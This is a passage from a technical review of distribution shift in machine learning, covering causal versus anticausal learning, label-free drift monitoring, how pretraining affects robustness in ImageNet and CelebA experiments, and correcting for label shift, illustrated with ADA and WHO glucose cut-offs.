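DivDis also assumes that the correct target rule fits the source labels. This holds for the practice with a gap in its readings. If the practice instead had patients at every reading, all labelled by the ADA rule, the WHO rule would disagree with some of those labels. Training would then steer every head away from the WHO rule, even though it is the correct rule at a WHO clinic.

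### Labels that cause inputs and labels that inputs cause

In these examples, unlabelled inputs showed where a label was needed. Whether these inputs can do more depends on the direction of cause and effect, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They call P(effect|cause) the mechanism and assume it contains no information about P(cause), how often each cause occurs. Predicting an effect from its cause is called causal learning, and the reverse is called anticausal learning.

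An annotator who labels a picture produces the label from the input, so P(Y|X) is the mechanism, and by assumption P(X) contains no information about it. A million extra glucose readings would determine P(X) very precisely without showing what cutoff the doctor uses. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled inputs with many unlabelled ones, is pointless for such tasks.

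Handwritten digits have the opposite direction. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. The mechanism is now P(X|Y), and with two labels, 0 and 1, the inputs are a mixture of two classes:

P(X) = P(Y=0) P(X|Y=0) + P(Y=1) P(X|Y=1)

When the classes have clearly different inputs, unlabelled data can suggest where the boundary between them lies. Suppose that people who have had an infection have antibody levels around 80, and everyone else around 20. A histogram of unlabelled levels has two peaks, and the valley near 50 is a sensible place for a boundary. Many semi-supervised methods depend on patterns like this, assuming that inputs in the same cluster share a label or that the boundary runs through a region with few inputs. But the developer cannot tell from the histogram which peak belongs to previously infected people, because swapping the names of the two classes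 leaves P(X) unchanged. That requires at least one labelled patient or outside knowledge.

The first section's mole photographs fit either description, depending on the label. Unlabelled photographs may help a model predict biopsy results, but by this argument they should not help it predict a dermatologist's verdict. Castro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to brain scans on which radiologists outline tumours by hand. A model trained on these scans learns to draw outlines as the radiologists do, and those outlines may not match the tumour's true extent. The causal direction is harder to determine for labels taken from radiology reports, because the radiologist may also have known the patient's blood test results.

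Inputs can also contain both causes and effects of the label, as when a disease is predicted from risk factors and symptoms. For this case, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that the useful information in unlabelled records is in the distribution of effects given causes, P(effects|causes). In the glucose example, the records might omit the diagnosis but show which patients the clinic booked for follow-up because of it. If the bookings begin at 110, the clinic probably uses the WHO cut-off. Unlabelled records can therefore reveal even an arbitrary cut-off if they include an effect of the labelling decision.

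### What unlabelled data contribute to the error

In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) quantify the argument by deriving rates for the excess risk, which is the expected log loss above that of the best possible predictor. They assume m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. Their causal model has k possible inputs, each with one unknown parameter for its labels. Their anticausal model has k′ classes, each with one unknown parameter for its inputs.

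| Direction | Change between source and target | Excess risk, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Input causes label | P(Y∣X) stays the same | k/m |
| Input causes label | P(Y∣X) changes | does not fall to zero |
| Label causes input | only P(Y) changes | 1/n + k′/(m+n) |
| Label causes input | only P(X∣Y) changes | k′/n + 1/(m+n) |
| Label causes input | both change | (1+k′)/n |

When the input causes the label, unlabelled target inputs don't help the developer learn the labelling rule. Under label shift, where only the label frequencies P(Y) change, the developer has to learn the new frequencies from the target inputs, but can use both the source data and the target inputs to learn what the inputs in each class look like.

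The bottom row is a surprising case, in which unlabelled data can be enough even though everything has changed. This works only if the developer knows the general form of each class's distribution in advance and the mixture can be split into classes in only one way. Even then, as Wu and colleagues note, the unlabelled data don't show which name belongs to which class. With two classes, swapping the names turns an error of 5% into one of 95%.

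The result for a changed P(Y|X) is too pessimistic for the two clinics. Wu and colleagues treat the target rule as unrelated to the source rule, so the predictor has only its initial guess. A model trained on ADA labels would still be right about every WHO patient outside the disputed band. More unlabelled readings would not correct its errors inside the band.

### Evidence from semi-supervised learning

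Schölkopf and colleagues tested their prediction on other researchers' published results. The clearest comparison is between a semi-supervised regression method and its supervised counterpart on 31 datasets. Before the analysis, Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven of the datasets to be anticausal and nine causal. Semi-supervised learning reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156). On the nine causal ones it usually made little difference (p = 0.6523).

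This evidence is encouraging but modest. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value that the two-sided version of their Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce. But nine datasets are too few to rule out a small benefit in causal tasks, and finding a significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ. Sorting the datasets into these groups also required judgement. Their comparisons for classification showed the same pattern but included only four causal datasets.

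Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested the difference in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, using published results on language tasks. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). Individual results varied widely. The causal cases had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so some gained or lost several points. Jin and colleagues warn that selective publication and uneven research effort across tasks may have influenced the averages.

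They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places further on, then added noise to whichever text was to be the effect. Unlabelled text improved the anticausal models by about 38 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text, and the causal models by only 2 to 4 points. The method may explain part of this gap, because it trained the models to restore corrupted text, and the anticausal task consisted largely of doing the same.

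The causal direction of a language task can depend on who supplies the labels. If writers state their intention before writing a message, the intention causes the text, whereas if other people read the message and guess the intention, the text causes the label. A dataset's name or subject is therefore not enough to predict whether unlabelled text will help.

Jin and colleagues found the opposite pattern for adaptation to a new setting with a few target labels. The average gain was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). This agrees with the theory that a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect a change in how annotators label them.

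### Independence is an assumption

All of this assumes that the mechanism and the distribution of causes share no information. Schölkopf and colleagues consider that plausible for a mechanism of nature, which works the same way whatever inputs it receives. The assumption may not hold for human labellers, because they can adjust their standards to the cases they see.

Some labelling rules depend on P(X) by design. A teacher who gives the top 10% of a class an A derives the cut-off from the scores, and many laboratories call a result abnormal if it lies outside the central 95% of results from a healthy reference group. Unlabelled scores reveal the teacher's cut-off, but only to someone who knows that the teacher grades this way. The ADA also used data to choose its threshold, but it needed patients' later diagnoses as well as their glucose readings.

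Jin and colleagues tested the assumption on translations by measuring how well the texts compress. If the original text and the translation process share no information, encoding the original first and then the translation given the original should take fewer bits than encoding them in the opposite order. This was true in five of six datasets, the exception being French translated into English, but the researchers had no reliable way to test whether the differences were statistically significant. The assumption seems to be a reasonable approximation for translation, but a developer has to judge it separately for each task.

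### Why pretraining works anyway

The success of pretraining looks like a counterexample to the strict argument. Pretrained models learn many annotation tasks from few examples, although most of their pretraining data had no labels for those tasks. In most of these tasks, an annotator produced the label from the input, so the strict argument implies that the unlabelled data should have been useless.

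Part of the explanation is that a photograph of a cat looks as it does because a cat was there. The annotator writes "cat" on recognising the animal, so the image and the label share a cause, and Schölkopf and colleagues group such tasks with the anticausal ones. Unlabelled photographs can reveal that cats, cars and trees form separate groups, and everyday words often correspond to such groups. A model that has already found these groups needs only a few labels to learn their names.

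Unlabelled data can also help a model that has too few labels to learn its task well. Castro and colleagues point out that, even in causal tasks, unlabelled data can make an imperfect model less sensitive to the particular labelled examples it received and reduce the number of labels needed for a given accuracy. von Kügelgen and colleagues add that a more accurate estimate of P(X) improves the estimate of a model's average loss, which depends on how common each input is. These benefits make it easier to learn the labelling rule from labels, but they don't reveal the rule without them.

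The pretraining text of language models also contains information about labels, even though nobody annotated it for the later task. It includes reviews next to star ratings, questions next to answers, and medical guidelines that state their cut-offs. A model can learn both glucose rules from such text, but not which one a particular clinic follows.

Inputs can form natural groups without revealing the convention used to label them. Photographs of tomatoes form a clear group, but a botanist calls the tomato a fruit and a greengrocer calls it a vegetable, and no number of photographs will show which of them labelled the data. Glucose readings may not form groups at all. Risk rises continuously with the reading, so there is no reason to expect a dip in the histogram at 100 or at 110.

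### Monitoring a model without labels

Many organisations monitor a model in use by checking whether its inputs or outputs have changed, because labels arrive late or not at all. Let T(X) be any quantity that such a monitor calculates, such as the average input, the model's confidence or the disagreement between two models. If the models stay fixed, the distribution of T(X) depends only on P(X), so a change in P(Y|X) alone cannot affect it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) presents this argument and reports tests in two domains, in which changing P(Y|X) alone left every label-free indicator exactly the same. Similarly, when the ADA lowered its threshold in 2003, patients' glucose readings did not change, so a monitor of those readings would have detected nothing.

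Label-free methods can detect only changes that also affect the inputs, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) acknowledges. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), such methods assume that changes in the inputs and in P(Y|X) often happen together. Even when they do, an alarm shows only that the inputs have changed, which could be due to covariate shift, label shift or a new labelling rule.

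A test in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) shows the limit. The paper introduces CALD, a monitor for prior-fitted networks, which are models pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. These networks take a labelled table as part of their input and label new rows without further training. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a new unlabelled batch while still labelling a set of known examples correctly. These aims conflict when the batch resembles the known examples, so the loss on those examples stays high. The network can do both more easily when the batch is different, so an unusually low loss triggers an alarm.

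CALD does its intended job well. The better of its two versions raised an alarm at least 99% of the time on six of the seven shifts that substantially reduced accuracy, and 71% of the time on the seventh. It also gave many false alarms on some harmless shifts, including on nearly every batch of a bank-marketing dataset.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues changed either the label frequencies or the labelling rule. For the new rule they left the inputs alone and systematically swapped the class labels. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance. Five of the ten datasets gave these results:

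| Dataset | AUROC, no change | AUROC, new label frequencies | AUROC, new rule | Accuracy lost under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 91 points |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |

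On nine of the ten datasets, the score under a new rule stayed within 0.03 of the score with no change, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling procedure had also slightly altered the inputs. New label frequencies barely affected accuracy, but CALD detected them strongly on seven datasets because they changed the mixture of inputs. It missed them on Bank Marketing, where the two classes' inputs overlap so much that changing their proportions hardly changes P(X). The experiment used only two random seeds, but this matters little for a new rule, because no label-free monitor could have done better when the inputs were exactly the same.

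Even a few labels can expose a new rule. *Time to Retrain?* presents CDSeer, a detector that uses labels for a subset of cases to find changes in P(Y|X) when the inputs stay the same. In the glucose example, suppose a model follows the ADA rule exactly, the clinic switches to WHO's, and 20% of patients are in the disputed band. Each randomly chosen new diagnosis has a 20% chance of contradicting the model, so the chance of at least one contradiction among 14 diagnoses is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. Someone who already suspected this change could check a single patient with a reading between 100 and 109. A change that affects only 1% of patients would take about 300 random diagnoses to expose with similar confidence, and more if doctors sometimes make mistakes.

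## Which shifts does pretraining help with in controlled experiments?

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) tested what pretraining contributes by comparing pretrained image classifiers with ones that weren't pretrained, using shifts whose make-up they knew. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with kinds of input missing from the source data, but not with biases in the source data. This agrees with the earlier argument about coverage. Some larger studies seem to contradict it, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measure robustness.

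### Accuracy and effective robustness

A pretrained model is usually more accurate than a model trained from scratch in the source as well as in the target. Its higher target accuracy therefore doesn't show that it copes better with the change. Effective robustness separates the two effects. Researchers first train a set of models from scratch and plot the target accuracy of each against its source accuracy. For many shifts the points lie close to a straight line, provided that both accuracies go through the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The line, with slope a and intercept b, gives the target accuracy to expect from any source accuracy:

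expected target accuracy = Φ(a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b)

effective robustness = actual target accuracy − expected target accuracy

Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5 (invented values). A model trained from scratch that reaches 80% accuracy in the source should then reach about 63% in the target. Suppose a pretrained model reaches 90% in the source and 80% in the target. Its target accuracy is about 17 points higher, but the line predicts 78% for any model with 90% source accuracy, so its effective robustness is less than 2 points.

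The measure makes sense only when the line fits well, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose shifts for which it does.

### What the starting weights can change

Fine-tuning begins from the weights that pretraining produced, while training from scratch begins from random ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out what difference this makes in logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input x the score w·x, a weighted sum of its variables. The label y is +1 or −1, and a positive score means that the model predicts +1. Training minimizes the log loss over the source examples:

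L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

The theorem requires that the source inputs leave out at least one direction of variation, as when every photograph was taken by day. It also requires that the loss have a minimum. This excludes data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, because the loss would then keep falling as the weights grew.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps of size η:

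new w = w + η Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

Every term in this sum is a multiple of a source input. The steps can therefore change the weights only in directions that occur in the source data, and whatever part of the starting weights lies at right angles to all the source inputs stays as it was. Within the directions that do occur, the loss has a single lowest point, w\*, and training with a suitable step size reaches it from any start. The result is:

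final weights = w\* + the part of the starting weights at right angles to all source inputs

In a two-dimensional example, one variable measures how dog-like an animal's shape is and the other measures how dark the photograph is. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". All the source photographs have a darkness of 0, and a shape weight of 2 fits their labels best.

| Starting weights (shape, darkness) | Weights after training | Score for a dog by day (1, 0) | Score for a dog at night (1, 1) |
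|---|---|---|---|
| Random: (0.5, −3) | (2, −3) | 2 | −1 |
| Pretrained on day and night pictures: (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Pretrained with cats and dogs swapped: (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

All three models give the same answer by day. At night, the randomly initialized model labels the dog a cat because nothing in its training corrected the weight on darkness. Pretraining had already set this weight to zero in the pretrained models. What those models learned about shape during pretraining made no difference in the end, even when it was the opposite of the source labels.

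Pretraining can also give a model a harmful sensitivity that fine-tuning does not remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on a model that learned to recognise tennis balls in pretraining. It remained sensitive to them after fine-tuning on a task without tennis balls, while a model trained from scratch on the same task was not sensitive to them.

A small fine-tuning set leaves out many directions because it has few examples. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied this case in diagonal linear networks, in which each weight is built from products of weights in two layers. When many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data exactly, pretraining can affect which of them the network learns. These solutions can give different predictions on new inputs from the same source, so pretraining can also raise ordinary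 source accuracy. Effective robustness is designed to subtract this kind of gain.

### Four altered versions of ImageNet

Deep networks are not linear, so the theorem is only a guide to what they might do. To test the idea on them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In an in-support shift, every target input could reasonably have come from the source, although some inputs may be much more or less common than in the source. In an out-of-support shift, some target inputs could not reasonably have come from the source. Of the shifts defined in the first section, label shift is usually in-support, while covariate shift can be either. For example, the practice with no readings between 90 and 115 faces an out-of-support shift if its next patients have readings of 104.

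The researchers built two shifts of each kind from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a tinted photograph, each pixel is 75% original and 25% added colour.

| Shift | Source images | Target images | Kind | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | all have a random colour | in-support | close to zero |
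| Label shift | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | the proportions are reversed | in-support | close to zero |
| Unseen tint | no tint | all have a random colour | out-of-support | substantial |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support | substantial |

All the models were ViT-B/32 vision transformers. The baseline was one such network trained from scratch. Training many of them would have taken too much computation, so the researchers drew the line through this network's accuracies at different stages of training. They compared it with two pretrained networks: CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, and AugReg, which had learned from labelled pictures. They fine-tuned both in full, either directly or after first training only the final layer. For CLIP they also tried setting the final layer from the written names of the classes before full fine-tuning.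 The choice of method did not change the pattern.

Under the label shift, the odds of a rare class against a common one are 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target, so the correct odds for an ambiguous picture change by a factor of 16. Pretraining provides no information about the new proportions, although methods that estimate them can correct for the change. The spurious tint also changes the correct odds. A blurred animal in the colour given to cats is more likely to be a cat in the source than in the target, so using the colour helps a model until the colours become random.

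The results changed little when the researchers varied the strength of the two biases, except that the pretrained models gained some effective robustness when 90% of source images had the colour of their class. Randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was close to an out-of-support one, and the pretrained models may have learned more from the few available. Lighter fine-tuning, with a very low learning rate or few passes through the data, also preserved substantial robustness to the spurious tint, because the model stayed close to its pretrained state. But these settings generally lowered accuracy in both source and target, so a developer choosing by source accuracy would have rejected them.

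### ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-V2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used many more models for natural shifts: 78 trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 pretrained elsewhere and fine-tuned on it. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by imitating ImageNet's original procedure, the best pretrained model gained only 1.80 points.

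Few natural shifts are purely of one kind, so the researchers divided each target set using a classifier trained to tell its pictures from ImageNet's. They counted a picture as out-of-support if it was more than five times as likely to occur in the target set as in ImageNet. In both Sketch and ImageNet-R (a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons), pretraining helped much more with the out-of-support pictures than with the in-support ones. The difference shrank but remained large after the researchers adjusted for the pictures' difficulty. However, only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 ImageNet-R pictures counted as in-support, so the in-support results rest on small and unusual samples.

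Pretraining does not help with every unfamiliar input either. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a pretrained CLIP model matched each target picture with the text of its correct label, then fine-tuned on other source data. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on pictures that had matched well beforehand, but could be almost zero on those that had matched poorly. This sorting partly selects pictures that the pretrained model already got wrong, but the fine-tuning methods tested did little to correct those errors. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what the model had learned about the target pictures in pretraining.

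ImageNet-V2 fits the rule of thumb only partly. The sorting method classed 8,080 of its 10,000 pictures as out-of-support, but pretraining hardly helped with those or the rest. People can barely see a difference between the two groups, so the method's classifier may have picked up details that matter little for recognising objects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the new photographs are harder, in which case better extrapolation would help little.

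The way the photographs were chosen supports this explanation. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected candidates from Flickr and asked paid annotators which ones showed a given class. The share of annotators who accept a picture is its selection frequency, and clear pictures score higher than confusing ones. The researchers chose pictures for ImageNet-V2 to match ImageNet's selection frequencies, but models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. Among pictures with the same measured frequency, the accuracy gap between the two datasets was about 20 points in the middle of the frequency range and 5 to 10 at either end.

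In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the loss to chance in these measurements. Only about ten annotators rated each picture, so some confusing pictures got high scores by luck. ImageNet's curators had already removed many confusing pictures, so the Flickr pool contained more of them, and a high-scoring picture from Flickr was more likely to be a confusing one that had scored well by chance. In their simplified model, with one illustrative choice of frequencies, ten annotators per picture produce a set in which about 71% (10/14) of the pictures are distributed as in ImageNet and the rest as in the unfiltered pool.

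Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new annotators and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. They estimate that correcting for this bias reduces the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. A gain of 1.80 points is small compared with the original drop but not obviously small compared with the corrected one, although the figures come from different sets of models.

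The main change in ImageNet-V2 was in which pictures represented each class. A new labelling rule is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy, since Recht and colleagues checked the pictures by hand and found almost all the labels correct. Changed label frequencies did not cause it, because both test sets contain equal numbers of pictures from every class. ImageNet-V2 therefore shows that very large pretraining sets can fail to remove a drop in accuracy, but it is weak evidence about biased source data and no evidence about concept shift.

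### Sixty-four photographs of hair

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a real bias using the task of telling blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use sex as a clue to hair colour. Their measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of sex and hair colour the model handles worst. For a model that relies on the clue, this group is likely to be blond men. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness by this measure.

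The researchers then made a small dataset without the bias. They used an image-editing model to change the hair in portraits of women from blond to brown or black, or the reverse, and discarded any changes outside the hair. Each original and its edited copy had opposite labels, so age, face and hairstyle no longer predicted the label. The same CLIP model, fine-tuned on just 64 of these pictures, had both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on such pictures were also robust, but needed many more to reach similar accuracy. The pretrained model also did better on men, who were absent from the fine-tuning data.

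A simpler dataset of 64 unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, also produced an accurate and robust model, though editing worked better. However, the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 sampled datasets, which a developer with only 64 labelled portraits could not do.

The experiment worked because the new examples removed the misleading clue and pretraining had already taught the model to handle varied faces. Combining remedies also helped in a test on satellite images, where the target images were several years newer than the source images and some regions were rare in the source. Pretraining and a method that gives each region equal weight each improved effective robustness, mostly by correcting different images, and using both improved it most.

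Later work supports the finding that pretraining alone doesn't remove this bias. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested a different remedy, a classifier that models what the pictures in each class look like instead of estimating the label directly. In a preliminary comparison on CelebA, pretraining on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures helped an ordinary classifier, but that classifier still had lower effective robustness than the generative one, which had no pretraining. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning updates cannot distinguish what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it, so a fine-tuned model may reproduce an accidental property of its data even on quite different inputs.

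The pattern is less regular in language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods. Raising the level of spurious correlation in the training data from 10% to 90% often, but not always, made the models worse.

### Studies in which pretraining helped with every kind of shift

The broadest comparison before Cohen-Wang and colleagues' work was more favourable to pretraining. For *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. Pretraining on ImageNet often helped when an attribute such as colour was misleadingly correlated with the label, and when some values of the attribute were rare in the source or missing from it. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) found that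 ordinary training with altered copies of the images was a strong baseline for such problems if it started from a suitable pretrained model.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) confirmed the benefit of pretraining with over 100,000 models in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. Averaged over five datasets and all the shifts tested, pretraining raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a small standard network, from 62.4% to 81.5%, and that of a vision transformer from 49.6% to 78.5%. Average accuracy rose for every training method tested, but misleading correlations were still the hardest kind of shift.

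These results mostly concern target accuracy, which is what Wiles and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues measured. Target accuracy rises when a model gets better at the task in general, so a gain of 19 points, though valuable to anyone using the model, could occur with no effective robustness. The published averages do not show how much of the gain would remain after subtracting the part that source accuracy predicts.

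The training data differed as well. Jeon and colleagues made 1% of the source examples contradict the misleading correlation, and Wiles and colleagues also included some uncorrelated examples. A pretrained model may learn more from such rare examples than a model trained from scratch, as in the tint experiment with a 90% bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point to earlier work on language models in which pretraining improved performance by helping models generalize from a few counterexamples. Pretraining can thus reduce the harm from a bias in the source data if those data include some counterexamples.

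Pretrained models can also avoid the source bias if they are used zero-shot, without fine-tuning on the source data. CLIP, for example, can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that zero-shot models are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones but usually less accurate on the source data, and that combining the two can preserve some of both advantages.

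Zero-shot models keep the biases they acquired in pretraining. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of them on ImageNet, CelebA hair colour and UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can suggest the wrong type of car. They measured the effect of model size with rank correlation, which is 1 if larger models always do better and 0 if size makes no consistent difference.

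| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

More pretraining data was associated with better results even when two clues were misleading, while the number of parameters hardly mattered. Careful data selection also seemed to help. Models pretrained on a curated set of about two billion examples averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models pretrained on an unfiltered set of similar size, although the models also differed in other ways. These results don't contradict the fine-tuning experiments, because training on biased source labels had not overwritten what these models learned in pretraining.

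### What the experiments imply for concept shift

None of these experiments changes the correct label of an input. An image of a cat keeps its label when it is tinted green or when cats become rarer, and a blond man is labeled blond in both the source and the target. The experiment that changes class frequencies tests true label shift, but none tests concept shift, so only the theorem connects these results to concept shift.

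In the glucose example, logistic regression needs two weights, one for the reading and one constant that helps set the cut-off. Source patients with different readings are enough to determine both, so the final weights don't depend on the starting ones. Suppose pretraining gives the model WHO's exact cut-off, and a developer then fine-tunes it to convergence on records from an ADA clinic. The records contain a few clerical errors, so the loss has a minimum. The model ends with the same cut-off as one trained on the same records from random weights. It will be wrong about patients in the disputed band at a WHO clinic, even though pretraining gave it the right cut-off for them.

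A large network might keep more of its pretrained rule, especially after light fine-tuning, but by the disagreement bound it would then make more errors at the ADA clinic. These experiments do not test how many labels it takes to move a pretrained model from one rule to the other.

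## What can be repaired when only the label frequencies change?

Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when Cohen-Wang and colleagues reversed the class frequencies in ImageNet. But a developer can correct this kind of error without retraining the model, and often without new labels, because only the new class frequencies are unknown.

### The Bayes correction

In the source, Bayes' rule gives P(X|Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) / P(Y). Label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, so the same expression can replace P(X|Y) in Bayes' rule for the target:

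new P(Y|X) = old P(Y|X) × [new P(Y) / old P(Y)] × [old P(X) / new P(X)]

The last bracket is the same for every label, so the developer can multiply the model's probability for each label by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that half of the patients in the training data had a disease, and that the model gives a new patient a probability of 0.9. At a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the two products are:

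disease: 0.9 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.18

no disease: 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.18

They are equal, so the corrected probability is 0.5. A patient with an original probability of 0.99 would still have about 0.92 after correction. With two labels, the correction moves the cut-off but never changes the order of patients by risk. Here, a corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to 0.9 on the model's original scale.

The correction is exact if the model's probabilities were accurate in the source, but it can't repair a change of rule. Suppose a model has learned the ADA's glucose rule perfectly, and a clinic that follows the WHO's rule starts to use the model. The model gives every patient a probability of 0 or 1, and multiplying and rescaling don't change these values, so the labels stay the same even with the correct new frequency.

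### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

A clinic may not know how common a disease is among its patients. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. In January, the model suddenly flags 5% of patients. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases, so it is not the true prevalence. But a developer who knows how often the model makes each kind of error can calculate the true prevalence from it.

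Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If π is the prevalence, then:

flagged share = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

If the model flags 18% of patients, the estimated share with the disease, π, is 0.08/0.8, or 10%. Among 1,000 patients, the model would flag 90 of the 100 who have the disease and 90 of the 900 who don't, for a total of 180. The developer can then use this estimate in the Bayes correction.

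With more than two labels, the error rates form a confusion matrix, C. Each entry C(i, j) is the probability that the model predicts label i when the correct label is j, and the developer measures it on labelled source data. The frequencies of the predictions in the target are then:

predicted frequencies = C × true frequencies

Applying the inverse of the confusion matrix C to the model's predicted label frequencies on the target gives the true frequencies. If the inputs within each class have not changed, the model's error rates carry over to the target, because its predictions depend only on the input. The model may be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, as long as its error rates are known.

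Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, provided that P(X|Y) stays the same, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and C is invertible. C is not invertible if, for example, a model flags half of the sick and half of the healthy, because it then flags 50% of patients whatever the prevalence. If C is close to non-invertible, the estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 unlabelled patients and a true prevalence of 10%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the model above, but about 7.8 points for one with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%. Uncertainty about the error rates increases both standard errors.

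Epidemiologists published a forerunner of this method in 1966, and researchers now use the two-label formula to correct counts made by language models. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses it because an automatic judge with many false positives would make the models look more authoritarian than they are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two items from different reviewers are similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so it should label about 3.2% of pairs as similar even when none are. When the observed share is lower than this, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which the paper replaces with zero. A slightly negative value may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates have changed.

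Many violations produce no such warning. If the model that follows the ADA rule makes no errors in the source, its confusion matrix implies that it will make none at the WHO clinic either. In a population like the American survey sample, the method would estimate that 28.5% of people are prediabetic, three times the share under the clinic's own rule.

### Why forcing the inputs to match can do harm

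Domain adaptation methods that make source and target inputs look alike can create a conflict between labelling rules. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, shifting two separate intervals onto each other lined up inputs that have opposite labels. The two labels are equally common in both the source and the target, so a difference in label frequencies did not contribute to the conflict.

When the label frequencies differ, matching the distributions of represented source and target inputs forces any classifier that uses them to make errors. Suppose 10% of source cases and 40% of target cases are positive. If the distributions match exactly, the classifier flags the same share f of cases in both settings. Its error rate is at least the difference between f and 10% on the source and between f and 40% on the target, so the two error rates add up to at least 30%.

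Zhao and colleagues prove a related lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

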